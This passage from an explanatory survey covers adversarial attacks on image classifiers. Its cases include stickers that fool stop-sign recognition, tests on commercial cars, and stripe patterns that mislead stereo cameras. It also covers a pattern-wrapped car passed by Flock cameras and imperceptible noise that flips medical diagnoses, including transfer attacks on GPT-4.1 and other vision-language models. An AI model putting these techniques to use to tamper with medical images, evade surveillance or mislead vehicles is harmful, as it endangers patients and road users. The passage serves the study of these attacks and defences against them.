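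The two teams disagreed about using real photographs. Eykholt and his co-authors argued that simulations miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and his co-authors objected that photographing every object many times is expensive and that the method does not extend to three-dimensional objects. For a flat sign, the photographs are fairly easy to take and align.

### The stop-sign experiment

The team built two classifiers. LISA-CNN, a small network trained on 17 common types of American road sign, classified 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN, trained on a collection of German road signs in which the team had replaced the stop signs with American ones, classified 95.7% correctly.

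They first photographed the signs from 15 fixed positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. A photograph counted as a success only if the classifier gave the target label and classified an unaltered sign correctly from the same position. With black and white stickers arranged like abstract art, LISA-CNN classified the stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs, which is the 100% in the headline result. Its confidence in that label ranged from 37% to 79%, and in the closest case the correct label was six percentage points behind. Stickers forming the words "LOVE" and "HATE" succeeded in 10 of the 15. A separate set of abstract stickers, computed for GTSRB-CNN, produced "Speed Limit 80" in 12 of 15.

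For the road test, the team mounted a phone in a car and drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph. They took every tenth frame of the video, cropped it to the sign and classified it. The abstract stickers produced the target label in 84.8% of these frames with LISA-CNN and 87.5% with GTSRB-CNN. The share of frames matters because a car would probably combine the results of several frames before acting.

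These results apply to research models, and no car acted on their output. The conditions favoured the attackers, who had full access to both networks and cropped every image by hand to match the pictures used in the search. When they cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in view, the targeted success rate fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN.

Eykholt and his co-authors did not report testing whether people still read the altered sign as a stop sign. They argued that the stickers would pass for graffiti, which most people expect and ignore, and so hide "in the human psyche". Later evidence partly supports this argument. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues showed 121 people computer-generated patterns that models detect as stop signs. With one method, 68% of people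 saw a real stop sign when the pattern contained the word "STOP", compared with 26% when it did not. People therefore seem to rely heavily on the lettering, so stickers that leave it readable probably don't change their judgement.

It is less clear that such patterns go unnoticed. Only 12% of people thought the patterns from one older attack were likely to appear in daily life, and only 14% thought so for another. Those patterns imitated signs where none existed, so the figures are only a rough guide to how people would judge stickers on a real sign.

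Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker needs much less expertise to cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. Makers of self-driving cars already have to plan for missing signs and for ordinary signs that the software fails to recognize. Stickers might last longer than a bag, but only if nobody sees a need to remove them.

### Would a detector be fooled?

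A car's camera records a whole street, so a classifier that needs a close-up of a sign is of little use alone. The car needs a detector, which draws a box around each object it finds in the scene and labels it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the sticker experiment. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones.

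Lu and colleagues gave several likely reasons why the stickers fooled classifiers but not detectors. Cropping each image closely and resizing it keeps the sign the same size, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. The classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had fewer pixels to alter. A detector's boxes are imprecise, so the stickers appear in a slightly different place in each one. A detector can also use the sign's surroundings. The group said that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, but did not claim that detectors were immune.

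Two months later, members of the same group produced one. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) found that a tiny change could hide a stop sign from Faster R-CNN in a single image, but hiding it throughout a video required large, obvious changes. They made three patterns that worked when inserted digitally into videos. When they printed the patterns and stuck them on a real sign, two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third and most extreme worked better, although poor contrast between the sign and the trees behind it may have helped.

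Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, succeeded more clearly by applying Expectation Over Transformation to Faster R-CNN. This detector proposes many overlapping regions of a scene and labels each one, so their attack averages the loss over the regions as well as the views. They altered only the red part of the sign and left the white letters intact so that people could still read it. In a car park, they drove at 5 to 15 mph towards an altered sign beside an ordinary one. In one video of 405 frames, the detector found the ordinary sign in every frame and recognized the altered one as a stop sign in one. It labelled the altered sign "person", the attack's target label, in 190 frames and detected nothing there in the other 214.

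The same pattern was much less reliable against other detectors. Chen and colleagues tested indoor photographs of it on seven, and four still detected a stop sign in at least 11 of 15 images.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), by the team behind the original stickers, responds with an attack meant to make detectors miss the sign entirely. YOLO v2 scores 1,805 possible boxes in each scene. The attack minimizes the highest "stop sign" probability in any box, which lowers the probability everywhere until the detector reports no sign. The search also moves and rotates the sign at random within the scene, because the earlier patterns failed when the sign moved. The team computed the patterns on YOLO v2, then used the same videos to test whether they also fooled Faster R-CNN. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed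 the sign. The poster covered the whole face of the sign, and the stickers were two rectangles at the top and bottom.

| Attack and setting | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

The videos began only 30 feet from the sign, a distance that a car at 30 mph covers in about 0.7 seconds. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a detector would detect the sign from where a driver normally starts braking. Eykholt and colleagues tested only the detectors, not the software that combines frames and controls a car. In the outdoor sticker tests, Faster R-CNN still detected the sign in about four of every five frames.

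*Rogue Signs* (2018) addresses the objection about cropping more directly. In a test from a moving car, a shape-based detector found the signs automatically and passed them to a classifier. The classifier gave the attacker's label in 95.74% of the frames in which the detector found the altered sign. However, the alteration was a full printed poster, and the car approached from about 80 feet at 10 mph.

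Lu and his co-authors were therefore right that the 2017 stickers did not fool standard detectors. Detectors in general proved harder to fool, but not immune. The successful attacks used patterns computed for detectors and usually worked best on the detector the attacker had full access to.

Researchers still use RP2 to test defences. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) had to reuse the published sticker positions for stop signs because the code for finding them is not public. Others have tried to make the stickers simpler or less noticeable. The attack in *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) uses one or two plain black or white stickers in the same position on every sign, so the attacker doesn't need a new design for each sign. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) moves the pattern to the edge of the sign, since drivers tend to look at the symbol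 in the middle. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was the first to show that printed signs could also fool a system in a commercial car.

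## Altered signs and patterned cars against products in use

An attacker who targets a commercial car usually has no access to its model and sees only what appears on the dashboard, so an attack that works on a research model may fail on the car. A few teams have therefore tested altered signs on commercial cars.

### Speed-limit signs and single cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reports a test by the security unit of Harman, a supplier of car electronics. The team chose speed-limit signs because most commercial systems in 2019 recognized no others. They computed the changes on their own classifiers, trained on German signs, and used only shades of grey so that the changes might pass for wear or sun damage.

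The team expected fewer than one in twenty designs to work on an unknown system, so they screened the designs before printing any. They displayed about 1,500 on a television, photographed the screen from many positions and gave the photographs to a second classifier. About 100 designs fooled it in more than 90% of the positions from which it read the original sign correctly. The team chose the final set from these, judging partly by eye how noticeable each pattern was.

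They then placed the printed signs among ordinary ones on a test track in the Negev desert and drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. All of them had already passed the screening, so an unscreened design would probably do much worse. The team also counted an attack as a success if the sign-recognition system froze for about a minute, which they had not expected and could not explain. If the car ignored a sign, they counted the attack as a failure.

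In February 2020 the security company McAfee reported a much simpler change, a short strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. A 2016 Tesla with a camera system made by Mobileye read the limit as 85 mph, and its cruise control began to speed up. A newer Mobileye camera did not make the mistake, and Tesla had already stopped using Mobileye's cameras in its newer cars. Mobileye objected that the tape could also lead a person to read 85, and a change that misleads people too is not an adversarial perturbation.

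### Four cars and thirty combinations

A result on one car may not hold for another. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the first large comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they call C1 to C4. To protect the manufacturers, they disclose only that the four are among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

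Wang and colleagues used a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. C1 could recognize only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed-limit signs, and C2 both, which made five pairings of car and sign. For each pairing, the team tried six sets of stickers meant to hide the sign from the car. The six came from three published methods, each computed on two surrogate detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. One method was RP2, the stop-sign sticker method, in the version its inventors had adapted to detectors. The team calls the other two, from 2019 and 2022, SIB and FTE. They chose these three methods because printed signs made with each one had already fooled research models other than those it was computed on.

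None of the methods had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. In white-box tests, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within about three percentage points of their published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB did better than the original. Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the later results.

Wang and colleagues drove each car towards each sign three times, at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They started about 50 metres away, beyond the distance at which the cars normally detected a sign. They scored each attack by what the car displayed to the driver. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the car did not display the sign before passing it, and an attack on a speed limit sign succeeded if the car did not display the new limit when it passed the sign.

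All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and surrogate, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The attacks therefore succeeded in 6 of 90 runs, or 6.67%. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transferring the same attacks between research models.

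The published rates were also a poor guide to which method would work. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, yet it hid the stop sign from C2 every time. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and its paper had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all four cars here. Although C2 recognized every altered 25 mph sign, the average of 6.67% understates the risk to its driver at stop signs.

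Three runs per combination are few, since an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably give the same results, because the car has many chances to detect the sign in each run and the outcome never varied. Testing one car already took over two hours, so they could not do many more runs without the light changing.

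The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by five brands but tested one model from each of four, so they assumed that all of a brand's cars behave alike.

### Detected signs stay in memory

While looking for the cause of the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found a feature they call spatial memorization. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has driven past it, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking also carries a detection from frame to frame, but typically for less than three seconds.

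To test whether the cars remembered signs, the researchers held up a sign in front of a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there, even after a minute. For example, they displayed the speed limit as they passed the empty spot. C1 did not remember the sign.

Memory of this kind makes it harder to hide a real sign, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it. It also makes it easier to get the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because that attack has to work only once.

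Suppose a car has 20 separate chances to detect a sign on its approach, and an attack works at each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

or about 12%. The chance that a fake sign registers at least once is

1 − 0.1²⁰,

which is practically 1. Even a poor fake that works with probability 0.1 at each moment would register at least once in about 88% of approaches, because 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

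Independence is a strong assumption, because the stickers, the light and the car's software hardly change from one moment to the next. An attack that has just worked is therefore likely to work again. If the outcome were the same at all 20 moments, hiding and faking would each succeed 90% of the time. Real cases lie between full independence and identical outcomes, and the all-or-nothing results in the car park suggest that outcomes at successive moments are closely linked.

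Memory also cannot explain the main differences between the cars. C1 displayed the stop sign despite every attack, even though it had no memory. C2 did have memory, but two attacks hid the stop sign from it for the whole approach, which took up to 22 seconds at 5 mph. The scoring may have helped C1, since even a brief display of the stop sign counted against the attack. A simpler explanation is that most of the stickers did not transfer to the cars' detectors. Wang and colleagues call memory a possible major factor and leave the other causes open. They suggest that C2's manufacturer may have tuned its detector to avoid false alarms or may still have been using an older design.

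### Success rates that allow for memory

Researchers usually report the average share of frames in which an attack works. Wang and colleagues show that this average can be misleading. Their example is an attack that never works in one half of the approach and always works in the other, which averages 50%. A car that remembers the signs it has detected will detect a real sign in the half where hiding fails, so a hiding attack with these results never succeeds overall, while a fake sign with the same results always does.

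They therefore propose two measures that estimate the result for a whole approach. Let d be the distance from which the detector normally sees the sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest time for which the car must detect a sign to store it. The car covers a distance of v·t in that time, so the approach contains

m = d / (v·t)

chances to store the sign. Researchers measure the attack's success rate in n distance ranges, such as 0–5 metres and 5–10 metres, and call these rates f₁ to fₙ. Each range contains m/n of the chances. For a hiding attack, all of them must go the attacker's way:

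SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

For an appearing attack, which makes the car detect a fake sign, one is enough:

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

With five chances and a success rate of 50% at each, SysHA is about 3% and SysAA about 97%.

In white-box tests, RP2's stickers hid a stop sign in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames, from the nearest range to the farthest. The average is 56.8%, but the stickers fail nine times in ten between 5 and 10 metres, where a car gets a good look at the sign. The formula multiplies the six rates, which gives 0.0065. At 30 mph a car covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds. If it needs one second to store a sign, m is 2.2, the exponent is 0.37 and SysHA is about 15%. If it needs half a second, SysHA is about 2%.

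Nobody outside the manufacturers knows the true value of t, but one second was enough for the three cars with memory. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph to obtain these revised rates for hiding a printed stop sign from research models. The transfer figures are averages over six target models.

| Method | White-box, average of frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, average of frames | Transfer, SysHA |
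|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Two of the methods have a higher SysHA in transfer tests than in white-box tests, where the attacker has full access to the model. The two kinds of test used different detectors, so these results do not mean that attackers do better without access.

Appearing attacks look stronger by the new measures. SIB's appearing attack looked weaker than the hiding attack from the same paper when success was averaged over frames. By the new measures, it succeeded in 87.6% of white-box approaches, compared with 45.1% for hiding, and in 64.2% of transfer approaches, compared with 12.4%. Refining an appearing attack also brings little benefit by these measures. One refinement raised the average for an RP2 appearing attack from below 70% of frames to above 80%, but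 raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

Wang and colleagues did not test appearing attacks on their four cars, so the greater danger from fake signs is a prediction based on research models. They note that an earlier study tested such an attack on one model of Tesla.

The formula also implies that a slow car is harder to fool by hiding a sign. If an attack works 90% of the time at each chance the car has to detect the sign, the range is 30 metres and the storage time is one second, a car at 30 mph has about two chances and the attack succeeds in 79% of approaches. At 5 mph, the speed used on the roof, the car has about 13 chances and the success rate falls to 24%. The 6.67% may therefore understate the risk from hiding attacks at ordinary road speeds.

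Neither measure covers an attack that changes one sign into another, as the original stop-sign stickers did. For speed-limit signs, the result would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one in the car's memory. If it does, the attack has to work just before the car passes the sign. Otherwise, it has to work when the car first detects the sign, which is then far away and small in the picture.

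### Stripes that change a distance

Cars also use cameras to judge distance, and a wrong distance can make a car brake even when no sign is involved. A University of Florida team led by Sara Rampazzi reports that repeated patterns such as stripes can mislead systems with stereo cameras, which are pairs of cameras mounted side by side (*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, September 2026).

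A stereo system finds the same point in the left and right pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. A near object shifts more than a distant one, just as a finger held close to the face seems to jump when you close one eye and then the other. For two parallel cameras,

distance = (focal length × gap between the cameras) / shift,

with the focal length and the shift both in pixels. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 0.3 metres apart, a shift of 20 pixels means that the object is 15 metres away. On a plain surface with one distinctive mark, only one shift makes the two pictures match. On a surface with stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 30 pixels matches just as well as 20, and it would put the object only 10 metres away. A shift of 10 pixels would put it at 30 metres.

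The Florida team and two Japanese universities found this weakness in several sensors, in conventional algorithms and in AI models. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place could have this effect. The team used simulations as well as a real vehicle and sensors at the university's test facility, but the announcement gives no success rates and does not name a commercial car.

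The output here is a distance rather than a category, but the three conditions still apply if human judgement means a person's sense of how far away the vehicle is. The case differs from the altered signs in that a conventional stereo algorithm, which learns nothing from examples, can make the same error. The cause therefore lies partly in the geometry of matching two pictures. Rampazzi also points out that the problem can arise without an attacker, for example from the regular bars of a fence. The team's defences target the ambiguity itself. One recognizes repeated patterns and stops a conventional algorithm from choosing the wrong match, and another modifies the AI models so that they respond differently to such patterns.

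### A patterned Toyota and a Flock camera

In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, tried to hide a whole car from Flock's commercial surveillance system. Flock's cameras photograph passing vehicles and read their number plates, mostly for American police departments. The company says it has more than 120,000 cameras across the country, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026).

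Swearingen's project, noRecognition, uses a program that learns by trial and error to generate patterns that detectors fail to recognize. With the YouTube channel Donut Media, he covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Cluley (2026) reports in *An "invisible" car?* that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. The number plate was in plain view because covering one is illegal.

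Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) pointed out that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), published in September, describes Donut Media's test in more detail and reports a less impressive result. The camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. With the pattern on the bodywork alone, it still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view through them. Carscoops suggests that the system also responds to details such as the wheels and the car's heat. Swearingen had already told reporters that the wheels were a problem.

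Swearingen is the only source for much of the rest. He says about 31 million tests went into the patterns, and he told Donut Media that a Flock camera saves no picture if its confidence is below 75%. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he also said that his patterns defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon's police body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. Even if that is correct, defeating a component in the laboratory is much easier than defeating the finished product, as the first attempt with the Yaris shows.

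Outsiders cannot easily check these claims. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) notes that Swearingen has published little technical detail, and Cluley reports that he keeps his strongest patterns offline so that manufacturers cannot train their software on them. A convincing test would need many passes with and without the pattern, at different speeds and in different light, as in the study of the four cars. Neither Cluley nor Carscoops includes a reply from Flock.

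The wrapped Yaris's pattern is clearly label-preserving, but it is also conspicuous. Anyone who watches the footage sees a car, and can pick it out more easily than any other on the road. The pattern could at most keep the car out of an automatic search. Carscoops also mentions a less conspicuous idea from Benn Jordan, a clear sticker for the number plate that people can read through but that disrupts the software reading the characters. Carscoops gives no figures for how often the sticker works.

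## A benign mole classified as malignant

A dermatologist who sends a photograph to an insurer could alter the image file first. Unlike a sticker on a road sign, the change would not have to survive printing, distance or bad light. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, tested how well such attacks work on classifiers for eye, chest and skin images.

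Their best-known example, which they published in *Science* the following year, is a photograph of a benign mole taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier for examining skin. A neural network classified the mole as benign with over 99% confidence. The team then added noise too faint to see, and the network classified the mole as malignant with 100% confidence.

### Three classifiers, noise and patches

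The team modelled its classifiers on three of the most prominent successes of medical image recognition. The eye classifier detected diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) serious enough to refer to a specialist. The chest classifier detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in X-rays. The skin classifier distinguished melanoma from benign moles. To build each one, the team further trained ResNet-50, a network already trained on everyday photographs, on public medical images. They kept 12% to 15% of the data for testing.

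On unaltered images the classifiers did about as well as the published systems they were modeled on, though the comparison is rough because the test images differed. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The eye and chest classifiers reached 0.910 and 0.937, compared with 0.936 and 0.90 for the published systems. The skin classifier was somewhat weaker, at 0.858 compared with 0.91 to 0.94.

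The team computed the noise with 20 rounds of projected gradient descent and an ε of 0.02, which is about 5 steps out of 255 if colour values run from 0 to 1. They also made adversarial patches, which are small, plainly visible pictures pasted onto the image. They computed each patch with a form of Expectation Over Transformation, the method used to make the turtle that a network classified as a rifle. They averaged over the training images and over positions, sizes and rotations, so that a single patch would work on any image. For comparison, they pasted in "natural" patches, made from the real image that the classifier had most confidently assigned to the wrong category.

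For the black-box tests, the team computed each attack on a second, separately trained network of the same design. The table shows each classifier's accuracy.

| Images | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Noise, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Natural patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
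| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

When the attacker had full access, the noise made every classification wrong. The classifiers' average confidence rose from between 90% and 96% on unaltered images to 100% on altered ones. A clinic that asks a doctor to check only the uncertain cases would therefore miss these errors. The shared design probably inflates the attacker's success rate in the black-box results, as it did in the CIFAR-10 transfer tests.

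The natural patches, which covered part of a picture with another real picture, did more harm than is apparent from the table. On chest X-rays, accuracy barely fell, but the AUROC dropped to 0.539, close to guessing. This can happen only if one category is much more common than the other, so that a classifier can be right most of the time by nearly always giving the same answer. On skin images, the AUROC fell to 0.482. The natural patches thus made two of the classifiers almost useless, while the adversarial patches reversed their answers.

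### Turning the camera

Noise and patches are plainly tampering, but a similar effect can come from turning the picture. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, looked for the rotation and shift that would do most damage to a classifier. If (u, v) is the position of a pixel measured from the centre of the picture, a rotation by θ and a shift by (a, b) move it to

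u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + a

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + b.

The attacker chooses only three numbers, θ, a and b, instead of one for every colour value. Engstrom and his co-authors allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width or height. For each photograph, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, and checked whether any produced a wrong label.

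A standard ImageNet classifier was right about 76.0% of the unaltered photographs. Its accuracy fell to 31.4% under the worst combination and to 45.0% under the worst rotation alone. A single random rotation reduced it only to 67.9%, so the choice of angle matters. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that no part of the picture was cut off, accuracy fell even further, from 73.6% to 15.4%, which shows that the lost corners did not cause the drop.

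Gradients work well for noise but worked poorly here. Following them for 200 steps reduced accuracy only to 63.1%, while picking the worst of ten random tries reduced it to 47.8%. The loss has many low peaks as the angle changes, and a gradient search gets stuck on one of them. An attacker doesn't need the gradient, because trying a few angles requires only the classifier's answers.

Skin classifiers have the same weakness as classifiers of everyday photographs. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, built melanoma classifiers that did as well as dermatologists on standard tests. They rotated and flipped the test images and changed their brightness and contrast. These changes led to wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of the moles and melanomas, depending on the collection of images. In one collection, doctors had photographed 79 moles and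 melanomas more than once, and for 24 of these (30%) the classifier's answer depended on which photograph it received. Nobody had chosen these photographs to fool a classifier, but someone who wanted a particular answer could take several photographs and send the one most likely to produce it.

Rotating a photograph of a mole to change its classification would be hard to call fraud. In their *Science* article, Finlayson and colleagues describe rotation as a possible ethical grey zone, because a dermatologist could hold the camera at any angle. A mole has no correct orientation, so every photograph is accurate. Only the doctor's reason for choosing one of them is dishonest, and the file does not record that reason. This defence is weaker for a chest X-ray, which has a standard position.

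### What is different about medicine

Finlayson and his co-authors argue that several features of medicine favour an attacker. One is that the correct answer is often in dispute. Even specialists disagree about some images, and an attacker can choose those. If half of a group of dermatologists would call a mole benign and half malignant, a reviewer who re-examines the photograph cannot show that the classifier's output is wrong. A classifier would also be most useful in these borderline cases.

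Standard positions and exposures also help an attacker, because the view varies little. Many medical classifiers start from the same few networks, which should make transfer attacks easier. Adding noise is also safer for the attacker than submitting another patient's image. Retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so a payer could check whether an image belongs to the patient, but noise leaves the identifying features intact.

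Hospitals may take years to fix a weakness after someone finds it. In 2013 most American hospitals still recorded diagnoses with the ninth edition of the ICD, published in 1978, although the tenth had appeared in 1990. Estimates of the cost of switching ran as high as $20 million for a large medical centre.

Doctors, insurers and drug companies could all have a financial motive to fool a medical classifier. A dermatologist in Florida went to prison for 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. To prevent such fraud, an insurer could require a classifier to confirm that a mole needs removing, but a dishonest doctor could then add noise to the image to get the answer "malignant". An insurer obliged to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier detected retinopathy could add noise to images of mild cases so that it detected none. A drug company could do the same to the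 scans that measure whether tumours have shrunk in a trial. These attacks are all hypothetical, and the *Science* article puts more weight on billing codes and the wording of doctors' notes.

### How large a concern

In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), published with the *Science* article, lead author Samuel Finlayson asks whether adversarial attacks are the biggest concern in medical machine learning and answers "Nowhere close!" He is more concerned about models used on patients unlike those in their training data, models that rely on irrelevant clues, discrimination and overdiagnosis. He considered attacks on images not very realistic in 2019 because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers to approve anything. He also did not expect many people to use such attacks to harm patients, since researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for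 over a decade and few people seemed to want to.

He wrote the article partly because senior people at hospitals and insurers were investing heavily in machine learning but had generally never heard of adversarial examples. He suggests asking of any system whether the people who supply the data want a different result than the people who run the model do. Often they don't, but where they do, he expects doctors to be much more comfortable with rotating an image, or choosing the best of several, than with sending an obvious fake.

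Recent tests partly support his ranking, since the newest models make serious mistakes without any attacker. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) applied 40 kinds of realistic disturbance to medical images. On questions about the images, the performance of specialized medical models fell by less than 20%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 54%. In *Trick-or-Treat* (2026), models including GPT-6 Astra were given an artificial photograph of a patient and a real X-ray. They reported signs that were absent from the photograph but fitted the diagnosis suggested by the X-ray.

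### A fingerprint at capture, and when to act

The *Science* article's most concrete proposal is a digital fingerprint. When a camera or scanner captures an image, it would compute a hash, a short code derived from the whole file, and store it securely. Changing even one pixel changes the code, so an investigator could later hash the image that reached the classifier and compare the two codes. A mismatch would show that the file was no longer the original, but the check would not reveal what had changed or prevent an attack. Routine compression also changes the code, so a mismatch alone would not prove fraud.

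A hash does not protect against anything done before the image is captured. In an updated version of the 2018 paper, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019) note that someone could apply an adversarial patch before the camera takes the picture. They imagine an ophthalmologist who sticks one to the lens so that the classifier labels every eye as diseased. The stored hash would still match. It would also match if a dermatologist had turned the camera or sent the most convenient of five photographs, the methods Finlayson considers most likely.

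Another proposal is to have a third party process the raw images, so that neither the doctor nor the insurer can alter them. American law sets standards for how hospital laboratories handle samples, and Finlayson and colleagues suggest extending these standards to cover data tampering.

They are less sure about when to act. The designers of the early internet deliberately left many problems for users to solve later, which kept the network simple and flexible. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor and co-author of the article, calls this the "procrastination principle". In medicine, it would mean waiting until hospitals and insurers have settled how they use these models. Acting early could make the systems safer from the start, which matters if hospitals take years to change anything. But regulators might guess wrong about the attacks and impose rules that are hard to undo.

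The article rejects one early measure, a ban on vulnerable models until they are robust, because robust models were not expected soon and patients would meanwhile lose the benefits of the existing ones. It favours small steps such as the fingerprint. That seems a sensible compromise, because a record of the original file is useful whatever form tampering takes, whereas a rule written for one kind of noise could soon be out of date.

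### Medical models since 2025

Medical classifiers remain easy to fool. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites experiments in which perturbations with an ε of 0.004 reduced accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI scans. That ε is about one step out of 255, as small as the noise added to the panda image.

In a small test, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, used almost the same perturbation budget as the 2018 experiments but only a one-step attack. Accuracy on 150 chest X-rays fell from 89.3% to 62.0%. Blurring the altered images to remove the noise lowered accuracy further, to 34.7%, about the same as guessing among three diagnoses. A majority vote over five slightly shifted or flipped copies brought accuracy back up to 72.7%. Gabriel and Yusuf also suggest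 that compression and differences between scanners, which can change pixels by similar amounts, may already be causing such failures in clinics. Their experiment does not show this, because they tested only noise computed to fool the model.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, also tested a transfer attack on a chat model with medical images. They used a freely available image encoder to compute noise for 100 chest X-rays, then showed the altered X-rays to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which misdiagnosed 61% of them. In one case, the noise changed its diagnosis from lung opacity, which was correct, to COVID-19, which it reported with high confidence and a detailed description of matching signs. The 61% is hard to interpret because it includes any X-rays that GPT-4.1 would have misread without the noise, and random guessing among the four possible diagnoses would be wrong 75%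 of the time.

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, kept the noise away from the part of the image that a doctor examines. Their attack works in four steps:

1. A separate program outlines the diseased area or organ.
2. The attack selects the ten largest square patches in the background.
3. It changes only those patches, by at most 16 steps out of 255, so that four surrogate encoders represent them like a picture with a wrong diagnosis written on it.
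4. At the same time, it adjusts the noise so that a surrogate gives more weight to the background and less to the diseased area.

In one case, the attack changed a model's description of a possible mole to a warning of malignant melanoma, much like the 2018 example. In another, it changed the description of a brain scan from a possible tumour to normal. Ghosh and colleagues rated the attack from 0 to 1 by combining its effect on the diagnosis with how closely the altered image resembled the original. It scored 0.67 against InternVL, an open general-purpose model, 0.41 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.34 against MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained to reason. They conclude that reasoning models resist the attack better, but tests on everyday photographs found little such benefit, and these models also differ in many other ways. The attack is less suited to some images, such as pathology slides,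 which have hardly any background to alter.

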